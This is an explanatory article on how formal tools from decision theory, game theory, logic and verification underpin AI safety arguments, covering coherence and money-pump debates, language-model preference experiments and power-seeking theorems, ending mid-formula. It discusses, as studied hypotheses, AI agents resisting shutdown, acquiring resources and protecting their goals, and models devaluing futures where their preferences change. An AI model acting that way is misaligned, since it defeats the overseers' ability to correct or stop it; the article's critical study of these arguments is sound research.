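# How AI safety arguments use decision theory, logic, game theory and formal verification

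## What formal tools are and why AI safety researchers borrowed them

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, including harm their makers neither intend nor foresee. Much of the field is experimental, with researchers training a system, testing it and reporting what it did. Other researchers use proofs. They describe an AI system in mathematical symbols, leaving out nearly everything about it, and prove a theorem about this simplified description, which is called a formal model. They then draw a conclusion about real machines. This last step relies on a bridging assumption, which is the claim that a real AI system fits the model closely enough for the theorem to apply. Mathematics inside the model cannot establish that claim.

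Most of these models came from four older subjects. Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning anything that chooses between actions, should choose when it is unsure of the results. Game theory studies agents whose results depend on one another's choices. Logic studies which conclusions follow from which premises, and formal verification applies logic to computer programs. Economists, mathematicians and computer scientists built these tools for other purposes, mostly decades before anyone applied them to dangerous machines.

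### The tools

Decision theory starts from preferences, a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. The outcome of a choice is usually uncertain, so the theory treats each option as a lottery, a set of possible outcomes with given probabilities. For example, a woman leaving home on a morning with a 30 per cent chance of rain must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is a slight nuisance, so she values that option at 8 whether or not it rains. She values going without at 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. The expected utility of an option is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Going without has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is less than 8, so she takes the umbrella. If the chance of rain were below 20 per cent, she would leave it at home.

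The umbrella example involves a single decision. A Markov decision process (MDP) models a long series of decisions, in which an agent moves between states by its actions and collects rewards. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state is its position and remaining charge, and the actions are to clean, to move and to dock at the charger. An action may lead to any of several states, since wheels slip on rugs, and the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The reward function assigns a number to each state or action, such as 1 point for each room the robot cleans. A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state. Suppose a full charge lasts for ten rooms. Under the policy "always clean", the robot earns 10 points and then its battery runs out. Under "clean nine rooms, then dock", it earns 9 points per charge indefinitely.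 The best policy therefore includes charging even though charging earns no points, and much of the worry about advanced AI grows out of this fact.

With a second agent, the model becomes a game. Suppose two bakeries on one street each decide whether to open on Sundays. If both stay closed, each owner values the week at 3. If only one opens, it takes the other's customers, and its owner gets 4 while the other gets 1. If both open, they share the same customers, lose their day off and get 2 each. Each owner does better by opening, whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 2 against 1), so both open. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Both owners would be happier if both closed, but either could then gain by opening, so closing together is not an equilibrium. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma.

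A proof system is a fixed set of axioms and rules from which a person or machine can derive statements mechanically. Sudoku is close to one. The printed digits are the axioms, and the rule is that no row, column or box repeats a digit. A solver derives "this cell holds a 7", and anyone can check the steps just by applying the rule. The proof systems that matter in AI safety, such as Peano arithmetic, have axioms about whole numbers. They can express statements about computer programs and even about themselves, which is how theorems on the limits of proof came into arguments about machines that reason about their own reasoning.

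A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For a lift, it might be that the doors never open while the cabin is moving. A tester can try almost none of the possible sequences of button presses, because ten buttons allow 10²⁰ sequences of twenty presses. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification, in this case for every sequence. A computer usually checks the proof. This specification doesn't require the lift to move, so a lift that never moves would also meet it.

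### Why researchers turned to mathematics

Twentieth-century writing about human-level machines was mostly speculation, as some of the writers admitted. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) dates the change to the 2000s, when people who worried about AI began to reason with decision theory and Bayesian probability. They adopted these tools partly because AI researchers were already modelling their systems as rational agents that maximise expected value, so both groups could use the same language. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which became the main centre for this work.

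The other part of the reason was that researchers could not study the systems they worried about, which did not exist yet, and waiting for them seemed reckless. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* that humanity cannot manage threats of extinction by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. One of his examples was a superintelligent machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the matter of the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. If the first failure may be irreversible, researchers have to reason about such systems before they have data, and they can write proofs without it.

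Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) applied expected utility theory to AI systems. He presented the paper in Memphis in March 2008, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is still the quickest introduction to the argument. His example was a chess-playing robot. He did not specify how it works internally, because he argued that any system that chooses actions to achieve a goal faces the same pressures. One is the pressure to have consistent preferences. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off by her own standards. Omohundro cited the expected utility theorem, under which an agent that does not behave as if it maximises expected utility is vulnerable to losses of this kind. He argued that markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that rivals currently exploit, whereas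 a machine able to rewrite itself would look for all its weaknesses and so come close to the rational agent of economics textbooks.

Omohundro concluded from this that the robot will try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't win games when it's off. It will also acquire more resources, because they help with almost any goal. And it will protect its goals, except in a few unusual cases he listed, because a future self with different goals wouldn't pursue its current ones. Bostrom later used the term "instrumental convergence" for the general idea that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful, such as staying switched on.

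The argument did not need an experiment on such a robot, which nobody could have run in 2008. But the mathematics covers only an agent that already fits the model. Omohundro argued from incentives, and by analogy with markets and evolution, that a real machine would repair itself until it fitted the model.

### The agent foundations agenda

MIRI's own shift to technical work was well under way by late 2013. In *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Open Philanthropy's record of a discussion with a grant-maker, Yudkowsky said his next job was to describe a batch of open problems "as quickly as possible". A year later, Nate Soares and Fallenstein gave the full list in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). Agent foundations is research that seeks a mathematical theory of agents and their reasoning as a basis for AI safety.

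Soares and Fallenstein named three challenges. Designers must build an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, and they must state beneficial goals formally. Since early designs will contain mistakes, they must also make the agent corrigible, meaning that it lets the people responsible for it correct it, alter it or shut it down. Most of the agenda covers the first challenge, where Soares and Fallenstein saw the most questions that a mathematician could start on immediately. They divided it into four topics, and in each they took a standard tool and pointed out where it fails.

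- World-models. In Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, an ideal reasoner weighs every computable explanation of what it observes and favours the simple ones. The reasoner stands outside the world it predicts. A real machine is a part of that world.
- Decision theory. To find its best action, an agent must work out what would happen if it took each one. A deterministic program will take exactly one, so it is unclear what the question means for the others. If copies of one program ran both bakeries, each copy would do whatever the other did, and closing on Sundays would leave both better off. Standard causal reasoning holds the other copy's choice fixed and recommends opening.
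- Logical uncertainty. Probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Someone may hold the complete blueprint of a marble run and still have no idea where the marble will come out.
- Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent that builds a cleverer successor cannot predict each of the successor's actions, or the successor would not be cleverer, so it must find some more abstract ground for trust. Soares and Fallenstein chose formal logic for this topic because engineers already rely on it where failure is intolerable, as in autopilot software. Kurt Gödel's theorem that a sufficiently powerful consistent proof system cannot prove its own consistency then stands in the way.

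Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that were open to progress now, neglected by others, useful for safe systems in particular, and too risky to hand over to the machines themselves. They thought program verification was "absolutely crucial", and it was the one borrowed tool that engineers were already using on real systems, but they left it out because an active community was already studying it.

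Soares and Fallenstein concluded that testing a powerful system is necessary but cannot be enough, and that somebody must also understand why the system should behave well outside the test. Their example was a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If the experimenters had run the search on a simulated board with only the features they thought relevant, they would never have learned that this solution existed. Theory has the same limitation, since a mathematician who left radio waves out of the formal model would also have missed the solution.

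MIRI used the history of computer chess to argue for starting with theory. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since no move follows of necessity from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly in principle, by searching the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but practical chess programs grew out of the idea. In an essay on its approach, MIRI looked for similar gaps in theory by asking what would remain unsolved even if the task were far easier. For example, nobody knew how to write a program to fill the universe with diamond, even if that were its only goal and it ran on a computer the size of Jupiter. MIRI took this as a sign that basic concepts were missing. The essay also cites Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out the theory of computation before there were computers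 to apply it to.

Chess is an easy case because its rules define the game completely, so Shannon needed no bridging assumption. Soares and Fallenstein recognized that their own case was harder. They wanted to understand exactly what problem a system should solve and why a particular practical system can be expected to solve it. They wrote that the second kind of understanding had to wait until such systems existed. They also accepted that early work might prove irrelevant. The outside reviewers whom a funder asked to read MIRI's papers in 2016 gave that risk more weight.

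Later work on the agenda largely attacks the standard models themselves. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees a screen, presses buttons, can hold the entire game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, is smaller than it, and is made of the same stuff. Most theories of rational choice describe Alexei. The purest case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and could not run on any computer. Every machine anyone will ever build is in Emmy's position, so on this account the usual bridging assumption is false, but how much the difference matters remains open.

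### What a theorem can do in a safety argument

Formal results serve different purposes, which depend on the bridging assumption in different ways. Omohundro wanted to predict behaviour. Prediction depends on the assumption most, because it loses its support if real machines do not resemble the model.

Showing that a design is possible requires less, because one example is enough. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues wrote programs that read each other's source code and cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, without letting a hostile program exploit them. This shows that such programs can exist, but not that a company would end up with one by ordinary methods. Impossibility results save people from searching for designs that cannot exist. Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive way to assign starting probabilities to the sentences of logic, and Will Sawin and Abram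 Demski proved that no program can even approximate it. An impossibility result holds only for its full list of requirements, so a design may become possible if researchers drop one requirement.

A formal model can also give a vague goal an exact definition. MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* gives the example of causation, which philosophers argued over for centuries until Judea Pearl and others gave it a mathematical form in the 1990s. Engineers then wrote software that infers causes from data. The danger is that the formal definition leaves out part of the original idea. Some able people announced that Solomonoff had solved the problem of inductive reasoning, but MIRI thinks he had not, for subtle reasons.

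The last job is to guarantee a property of one particular system, as verification does for the lift. MIRI's slogan for advanced AI in 2013 was that a system with a proof might work, and "If we don’t prove it correct, it definitely won’t work." The first claim is modest, but the second is a forecast about engineering that no theorem supports.

### Whether the theorem is true and whether it applies

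The slogan comes from MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), which also gives a clear, small example of a sound theorem with a faulty link to the real-world claim it was meant to support. In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme based on a large number n, the product of two secret primes. The sender encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by n, and the owner decrypts it by using the primes to find a square root. Rabin proved that anyone able to decrypt could also factor n, which cryptographers believed was infeasible for large n. People therefore called the scheme "provably secure".

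Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker can find the secret primes by tricking the owner into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. Suppose n is 77. The attacker picks 10, squares it, divides by 77, and sends the remainder, 23, as though it were an ordinary message. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave a remainder of 23, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67. The owner's software returns one of them, say 45. The attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so the secret primes are 7 and 11. If the software returns 10 or 67, the attacker learns nothing and tries again with another number. The attack works because, as Rabin had proved, anyone who can decrypt messages can also factor n, and here the owner's software does the decrypting for the attacker.

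Rabin's theorem is still true after Rivest's remark, but the assumption that a real attacker only intercepts messages was false. A theorem itself can also be wrong. Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme in 2007 with a four-page security proof. The proof contained an error, and two years later another team broke the scheme. A reader therefore needs to check both the proof and its assumptions.

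This warning about safety-critical software predates the AI debate. In *The Limits of Correctness*, written for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, Smith (1985) described an American missile-warning system that mistook the rising moon for an attack in 1960, and asked whether a proof that its programs were correct would have helped. Peter Ladkin summarizes the core of Smith's answer: verification compares a program with a model, but mathematics can't tell us how the model relates to the world. If the designers forgot the moon, their specification would have left it out too, and proving that the programs met that specification would not have exposed the mistake.

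In 2008 or 2014, researchers had no way to test this second question for arguments about advanced AI. Capable AI agents now write software, use the web and work for long stretches without help, so a researcher can give one a task, announce a shutdown and see whether it interferes. Because these agents were trained on data and nobody wrote a utility function into them, researchers have to measure how well the expected-utility model describes them. The older evidence is mixed. Burden and colleagues observe that training typically pushes a system to maximise expected reward or minimise expected error, but also that humans have general intelligence without obviously maximising anything. Experiments on agents cannot test some results, such as proofs that a question is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input. Observing a few agents, however capable, can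 neither confirm nor refute a theorem about all possible programs.

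## The argument that capable AI systems will maximise expected utility

Omohundro's chess robot resists unplugging because it maximises expected utility. He expected advanced machines to maximise expected utility too, partly because of a theorem from economics that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Safety researchers combined the theorem with examples of self-defeating trades to argue that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will make choices that leave it worse off by its own preferences. They call this a coherence argument. For years it was a standard reason to expect trouble from any sufficiently capable AI, whatever its design.

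### The theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered an agent that ranks lotteries. The agent weakly prefers lottery A to lottery B if it likes A at least as much, and strictly prefers A if it likes A more. They placed four conditions, or axioms, on the ranking.

- Completeness. For any lotteries A and B, the agent weakly prefers A to B, or B to A, or both. If both, it is indifferent.
- Transitivity. If it weakly prefers A to B and B to C, it weakly prefers A to C.
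- Continuity. If it strictly prefers A to B and B to C, there are probabilities p and q, above 0 and below 1, such that it prefers pA + (1 − p)C to B, and B to qA + (1 − q)C. A small enough risk of C is worth taking for A, and a large enough one is not.
- Independence. If it strictly prefers A to B, then for any C and any p above 0 and below 1 it prefers pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C. Adding the same chance of C to both sides changes nothing.

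A ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if a utility function can assign each outcome a number so that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. The numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The proof shows how to derive utilities from preferences. Suppose a prize draw offers a beach holiday, a city break or nothing, and a player likes them in that order. Give the beach a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. She likes the city break exactly as much as some chance of the beach, say 70 per cent, with nothing otherwise, so the city break has a utility of 0.7. Independence lets her replace the city break with that gamble wherever it occurs. A coin toss between the city break and nothing is then as good as a 35 per cent chance of the beach, and its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Every lottery reduces in this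 way to a chance of the beach equal to its expected utility, and she prefers the lottery with the highest chance.

This theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. It does not involve trades, losses or rivals, and anyone applying it to a machine has to argue separately that the machine satisfies the axioms.

### Money pumps

The usual argument uses a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it with a sure loss. In an example from *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023), an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. If it starts with an apple and £1, it has an apple and 97p after three trades, and an apple and 1p after 33 rounds of these trades. It could have kept the apple and the £1 by refusing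 every offer, so its strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy was better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

In Arbital's online introduction *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais to construct a money-pump argument for the independence axiom. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. With the utility of nothing set at 0, the first choice means u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second means 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first.

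A trader can exploit such a person by offering a coin toss. If it lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, she gets whatever a switch selects, either the certain million or the 90 per cent chance of five million. The switch starts at the certain million. Before the toss, she is choosing between a 50 per cent chance of one million and a 45 per cent chance of five million, so she pays a penny to move the switch. If the coin lands tails, she pays another penny to move it back. A player who foresaw the second payment would refuse the first, so this money pump works only on short-sighted players. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published more careful pumps, for agents that know all the offers in advance.

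An agent can also waste resources even when no trader exploits it. Yudkowsky's example is a hospital administrator who wants only to save lives. The administrator can buy a $1 million liver transplant that saves one child or a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three people. An administrator who buys the transplant and declines the machine could have saved two more lives and kept $900,000. To avoid such waste, the administrator has to act as if a life had a consistent price, even if the idea is repugnant.

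### From money pumps to dangerous machines

The safety argument, in the form that Bales reconstructs from Omohundro and Yudkowsky and with the danger spelled out, runs as follows.

1. An agent that violates any of the four axioms is open to a money pump.
2. Highly capable AI systems will not be open to money pumps, because their developers, their competitors or the systems themselves will remove the weakness.
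3. So highly capable systems will satisfy the axioms and behave as if they maximise expected utility.
4. A system that does this will tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, which makes it dangerous unless its utility function matches what people want.

The words "as if" matter. Nobody has to find a table of utilities inside the machine, since the claim concerns only its choices.

Omohundro was more ambitious than Yudkowsky, and in a 2007 paper set out to derive the expected utility theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities, without assuming the axioms. Yudkowsky admitted that the demonstrations in the Arbital introduction were intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and named Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the actual theorem. He also conceded that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but thought this would make little difference to human observers.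 If a machine much smarter than us still has circular preferences somewhere, we probably won't be able to see them, so it will look coherent to us.

### The missing theorem

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the theorems that safety researchers had cited and concluded that none supports the claim about money pumps. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed their axioms about preferences. The "Dutch book" results concern bets that lose in every outcome, and an agent avoids these if its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, whatever its preferences. Wald's theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

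Thornley mainly challenged completeness, which requires an agent to either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. An agent that has to take A or B will take one of them, but it may do so without having a preference or being indifferent. If someone is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one pot will make them choose it. But someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them when a dollar comes with the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one violates completeness.

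Such an agent seems vulnerable to a money pump. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A and swaps it for B, since it prefers neither. It then swaps B for A− for the same reason, and ends up with the original egg and a dollar less.

However, the agent didn't have to make the second swap. Thornley's agent follows the rule of never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A, it declines A− and keeps the album. Declining doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B. Thornley showed that the rule never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one. The agent avoids every pump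 of this kind, yet no utility function describes its preferences, because utilities are numbers, which can always be compared, and some of its options can't be. This also weakens the arguments for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's pumps for them assume completeness.

Yudkowsky replied that there is a coherence theorem. He combined Wald's theorem with two money pumps. One exploits any agent with cyclic preferences, and the other exploits an agent that cannot compare two goods, by swapping them in whichever direction completes the pump. Thornley's rule blocks the second pump. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that people should have stated the condition in Wald's theorem but thought the omission harmless. Thornley thought it mattered, because completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish.

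A better objection is that the rule itself fills in part of the agent's missing ranking every time the agent declines something because of an earlier choice. Over a long life, the agent may look much like one that picked a utility function at random and stuck to it. Critics added that if chance decides which offers arrive, the agent must fill in the ranking beforehand or risk a dominated plan. Thornley answered that bad luck can leave any agent with less than it might have had, including one that maximises expected utility. Thornley seems to be right on the logic, and there is no theorem of the kind claimed. But the objection still has some force for predicting behaviour, since an agent can drift towards something like a utility function without starting with one.

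Other defenders say the critics are attacking only one part of a larger case. Yudkowsky compares the many theorems to spotlights that all point at the same place. On this view, each theorem is moderate evidence, and the rest of the evidence is the success of control theory, learning theory and game theory, which all use expected utility, so a critic should produce a formalism that does better. This is a good reason to use expected utility when studying systems that pursue goals, but a much weaker reason to think that training will produce a system that fits the model. Thornley accepts that trained systems may maximise expected utility for other reasons, and that systems that don't could still be dangerous, but wants to keep incomplete preferences available as a way to build agents that accept being shut down.

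### Whether capable systems would bother

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work for predicting behaviour, but finds a gap in the argument at continuity, for which nobody has a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but will not accept any risk of C, however small, to get A instead of B. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of C, and the same to avoid a 0.01 per cent chance. That is odd, but the agent gets a lower risk of C for its penny, so it does not face a sure loss. An AI that counted infinite suffering as infinitely bad might well behave like this. A modeller could drop continuity or keep it as a simplification, but could not claim that the threat of exploitation rules out agents that violate it.

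Bales's larger objection is to the second premise. Company boards face ruthless competition, and many decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the board's preferences form a cycle even though each director's are coherent. Bales offers this only as a suggestive case, and it doesn't show that anyone has ever used such a cycle to take money from a board. But that may support the objection, since incoherence does little harm if nobody exploits it.

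Omohundro expected a self-rewriting machine to look for such weaknesses even so, but Bales doubts that the search would be worthwhile. Real exploiters rely on lies, threats and better information, and an AI whose preferences have no such weaknesses can still be defrauded. The effort spent on fixing its preferences could instead go into teaching it about, for example, the stock market. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable if the system describes the world in fine detail.

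Even an AI that trains its own successor has a reason to pass on cyclic preferences unchanged. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but trains its successor to prefer A to C instead. The successor will then pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI considers worse than C.

The hospital example is the hardest for Bales to answer, because the waste occurs without anyone exploiting the system. He accepts that incoherent preferences can lead to losses in ordinary events, but thinks this gives a system reason to guard only against losses that are likely to arise naturally, not against every money pump an adversary could devise. This leaves the plausible but much weaker conclusion that development will push capable systems closer to being expected utility maximisers, especially in situations they meet often or where somebody is likely to exploit them.

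### Whether the conclusion predicts anything

Even if capable systems satisfy all four axioms, that doesn't settle what they will do. The fruit trader looked irrational, but it may have wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, and been happy to pay for each. Described this way, its preferences contain no cycle.

Shah (2018) pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to doing exactly what the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) illustrates this with a creature that only twitches on the ground, which perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. Such a creature is harmless, so the fact that a system maximises expected utility does not by itself imply that it is dangerous.

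Grace accepts the logic but thinks the relevant question is which behaviour is likely, and a coherence argument can change the odds without ruling anything out. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on what is going on inside it. Grace imagines an assistant bot that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it first had for $5. An observer could invent a utility function that fits these choices, such as one that values saying yes to salespeople. But if the bot actually wants its owner to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two inconsistently, the bot, its makers and its users all have a reason to want the inconsistency removed.

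Grace guesses that such repairs leave an agent close to where it began, but less wasteful. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of trades. An agent that wastes less pursues what it wants more effectively, so pressure towards coherence is also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and humans still fail Allais's test after hundreds of thousands of years under it.

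This reply saves the argument by adding an assumption about the goals AI systems start with, and Bales thinks every successful version of the argument will need such an assumption. A system that values each chess victory equally, at any time and place and without limit, has a use for more resources, while one that values a particular series of twitches does not. The prediction that a system will seek resources therefore depends on its goal, and expected utility theory doesn't explain where goals come from. If we knew enough about a system's goals to make the expected utility model informative, the model might add little. Bales would still use it alongside game theory, cognitive science and informal ideas of goal-directedness, and would treat all such models as "small islands of evidence in a vast sea of uncertainty".

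### Measurements on language models

Since 2025 researchers have tried to test whether the choices of language models, the systems behind chatbots, fit a utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, because an option's position can affect the answer.

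They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are equal, each outcome has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and the chance of choosing the one with the higher mean rises as the gap between them grows. The fit was better for larger language models, and in the largest ones fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. The fitted utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was also closer to its expected utility in larger models. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose their highest-utility option just over 60 per cent of the time.

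The answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues note that this is not evidence of active resistance to change.

A good fit to these choices confirms that one ranking predicts most of the answers. It is weak evidence for completeness, because a model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot report a preferential gap. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added "Equal" and "Depends" to the possible answers in a set of moral dilemmas and counted those replies separately, so a model had at least a chance to decline the comparison. Only the lottery questions test for expected utility rather than a simple ranking. A good fit also would not show that pressure against exploitation produced the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that large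 models' utilities resemble one another, and suspect that overlapping training text is the cause.

Later experiments made the fit look less impressive. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-step ladder for each outcome. They had models compare every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers an outcome to some statement should also prefer an improved version of that outcome, so its choices should never shift towards the fixed statement as the steps improve. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5 per cent of the ladder comparisons met this condition. Yet when models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time, a preference they often failed to carry over to comparisons with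 the fixed statements.

The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as failure, and a curve moving steadily in one direction still accounted for 93 per cent of the variation on average. That strictness is a weaker explanation for the results on model size. Without step-by-step reasoning, the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 25.3, 54.1 and 41.3 per cent, from smallest to largest. With reasoning, they scored 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent. Reasoning helped more than size did, and the middle model scored highest both times. Models did worst on religion and personal freedom, topics on which an agent might well have preferential gaps and choose arbitrarily. A forced-choice test cannot distinguish such arbitrary choices from contradictory preferences.

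Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether the remaining cycles are noise around one ranking. If they are, a model that picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Seven open-weight models broke this condition more than noise would allow, even when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed. Asked whom a runaway car should kill, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

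Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model contains several coherent rankings and uses one or another when it answers, which would make it similar to Bales's company board. In some cases their fitted mixtures needed the equivalent of almost five rankings, though in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task a single ranking received all the weight. Cycles also appeared when models were asked which of two cities has more people. That question doesn't involve values, so a cycle alone is poor evidence that a model's values conflict.

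The evidence for coherence is stronger in narrow financial choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by expected return and risk. The models' rankings were transitive or very nearly so, and they rejected investments that were worse in every respect. But changing an option's position on the menu, or adding a third investment that nobody should want, could change how much a model valued an option. These shifts alter choices only when two options are almost equal, so a trader who exploited them would gain little each time. Buchanan and Foster also trained one open model to show whatever attitude to risk they specified, so developers can set at least this part of a utility function directly.

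It is unclear whether training generally makes models more coherent. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models on gambles and found few violations of transitivity, all from versions tuned for chat or instructions. Ajayi and colleagues found the reverse, with an untuned version of the model GLM-4.5 in last place at 10.1 per cent.

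The safety argument depends on preferences that guide action, and the preferences a model reports in a questionnaire may not guide what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities that predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome was either one the model had ranked highly or one it had ranked low. Judges who could not see which outcome was promised preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

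The models could have done better work, since the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time when Zhou and Ackerman urged them to try hard. The sponsor also made some difference, because work for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work with no sponsor. So a utility function can predict a model's stated choices very well without predicting how hard the model will work for what it chose. The experiment covers only single pieces of writing, and an agent that runs for days and spends money has many other ways to favour one outcome over another.

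## Theorems saying that most goals reward gaining power

Bostrom argued in 2012 that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. If this idea, which he called the instrumental convergence thesis, is right, we can predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals. Later writers grouped most of the items on his list under the heading of power.

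Bostrom's claim was too imprecise to prove because he didn't specify how to measure a "wide range" of goals. Critics such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador thought the worry that AI would seek power came from projecting human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute with a formal model that contains no human traits. The final version appeared in 2021, and most later theorems on the subject build on it.

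### Making the thesis provable

Turner and colleagues replaced Bostrom's intelligent agent with an optimal policy in a Markov decision process, meaning a policy that collects as much reward as possible. They kept the states and actions fixed and varied the reward function, which represents the agent's goal. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how patient the agent is. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value, so a reward three steps away counts for an eighth if γ is 0.5 and 97 per cent if γ is 0.99.

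Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Going left takes it into a shutdown state, which it can never leave. Going right takes it into room A, which connects to rooms B and C. At each step the agent can stay where it is or move to another room, but it cannot return to the fork.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a reward function R, let V*(s, γ) be the total discounted reward that an agent collects from state s onwards if it acts optimally. Then

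POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

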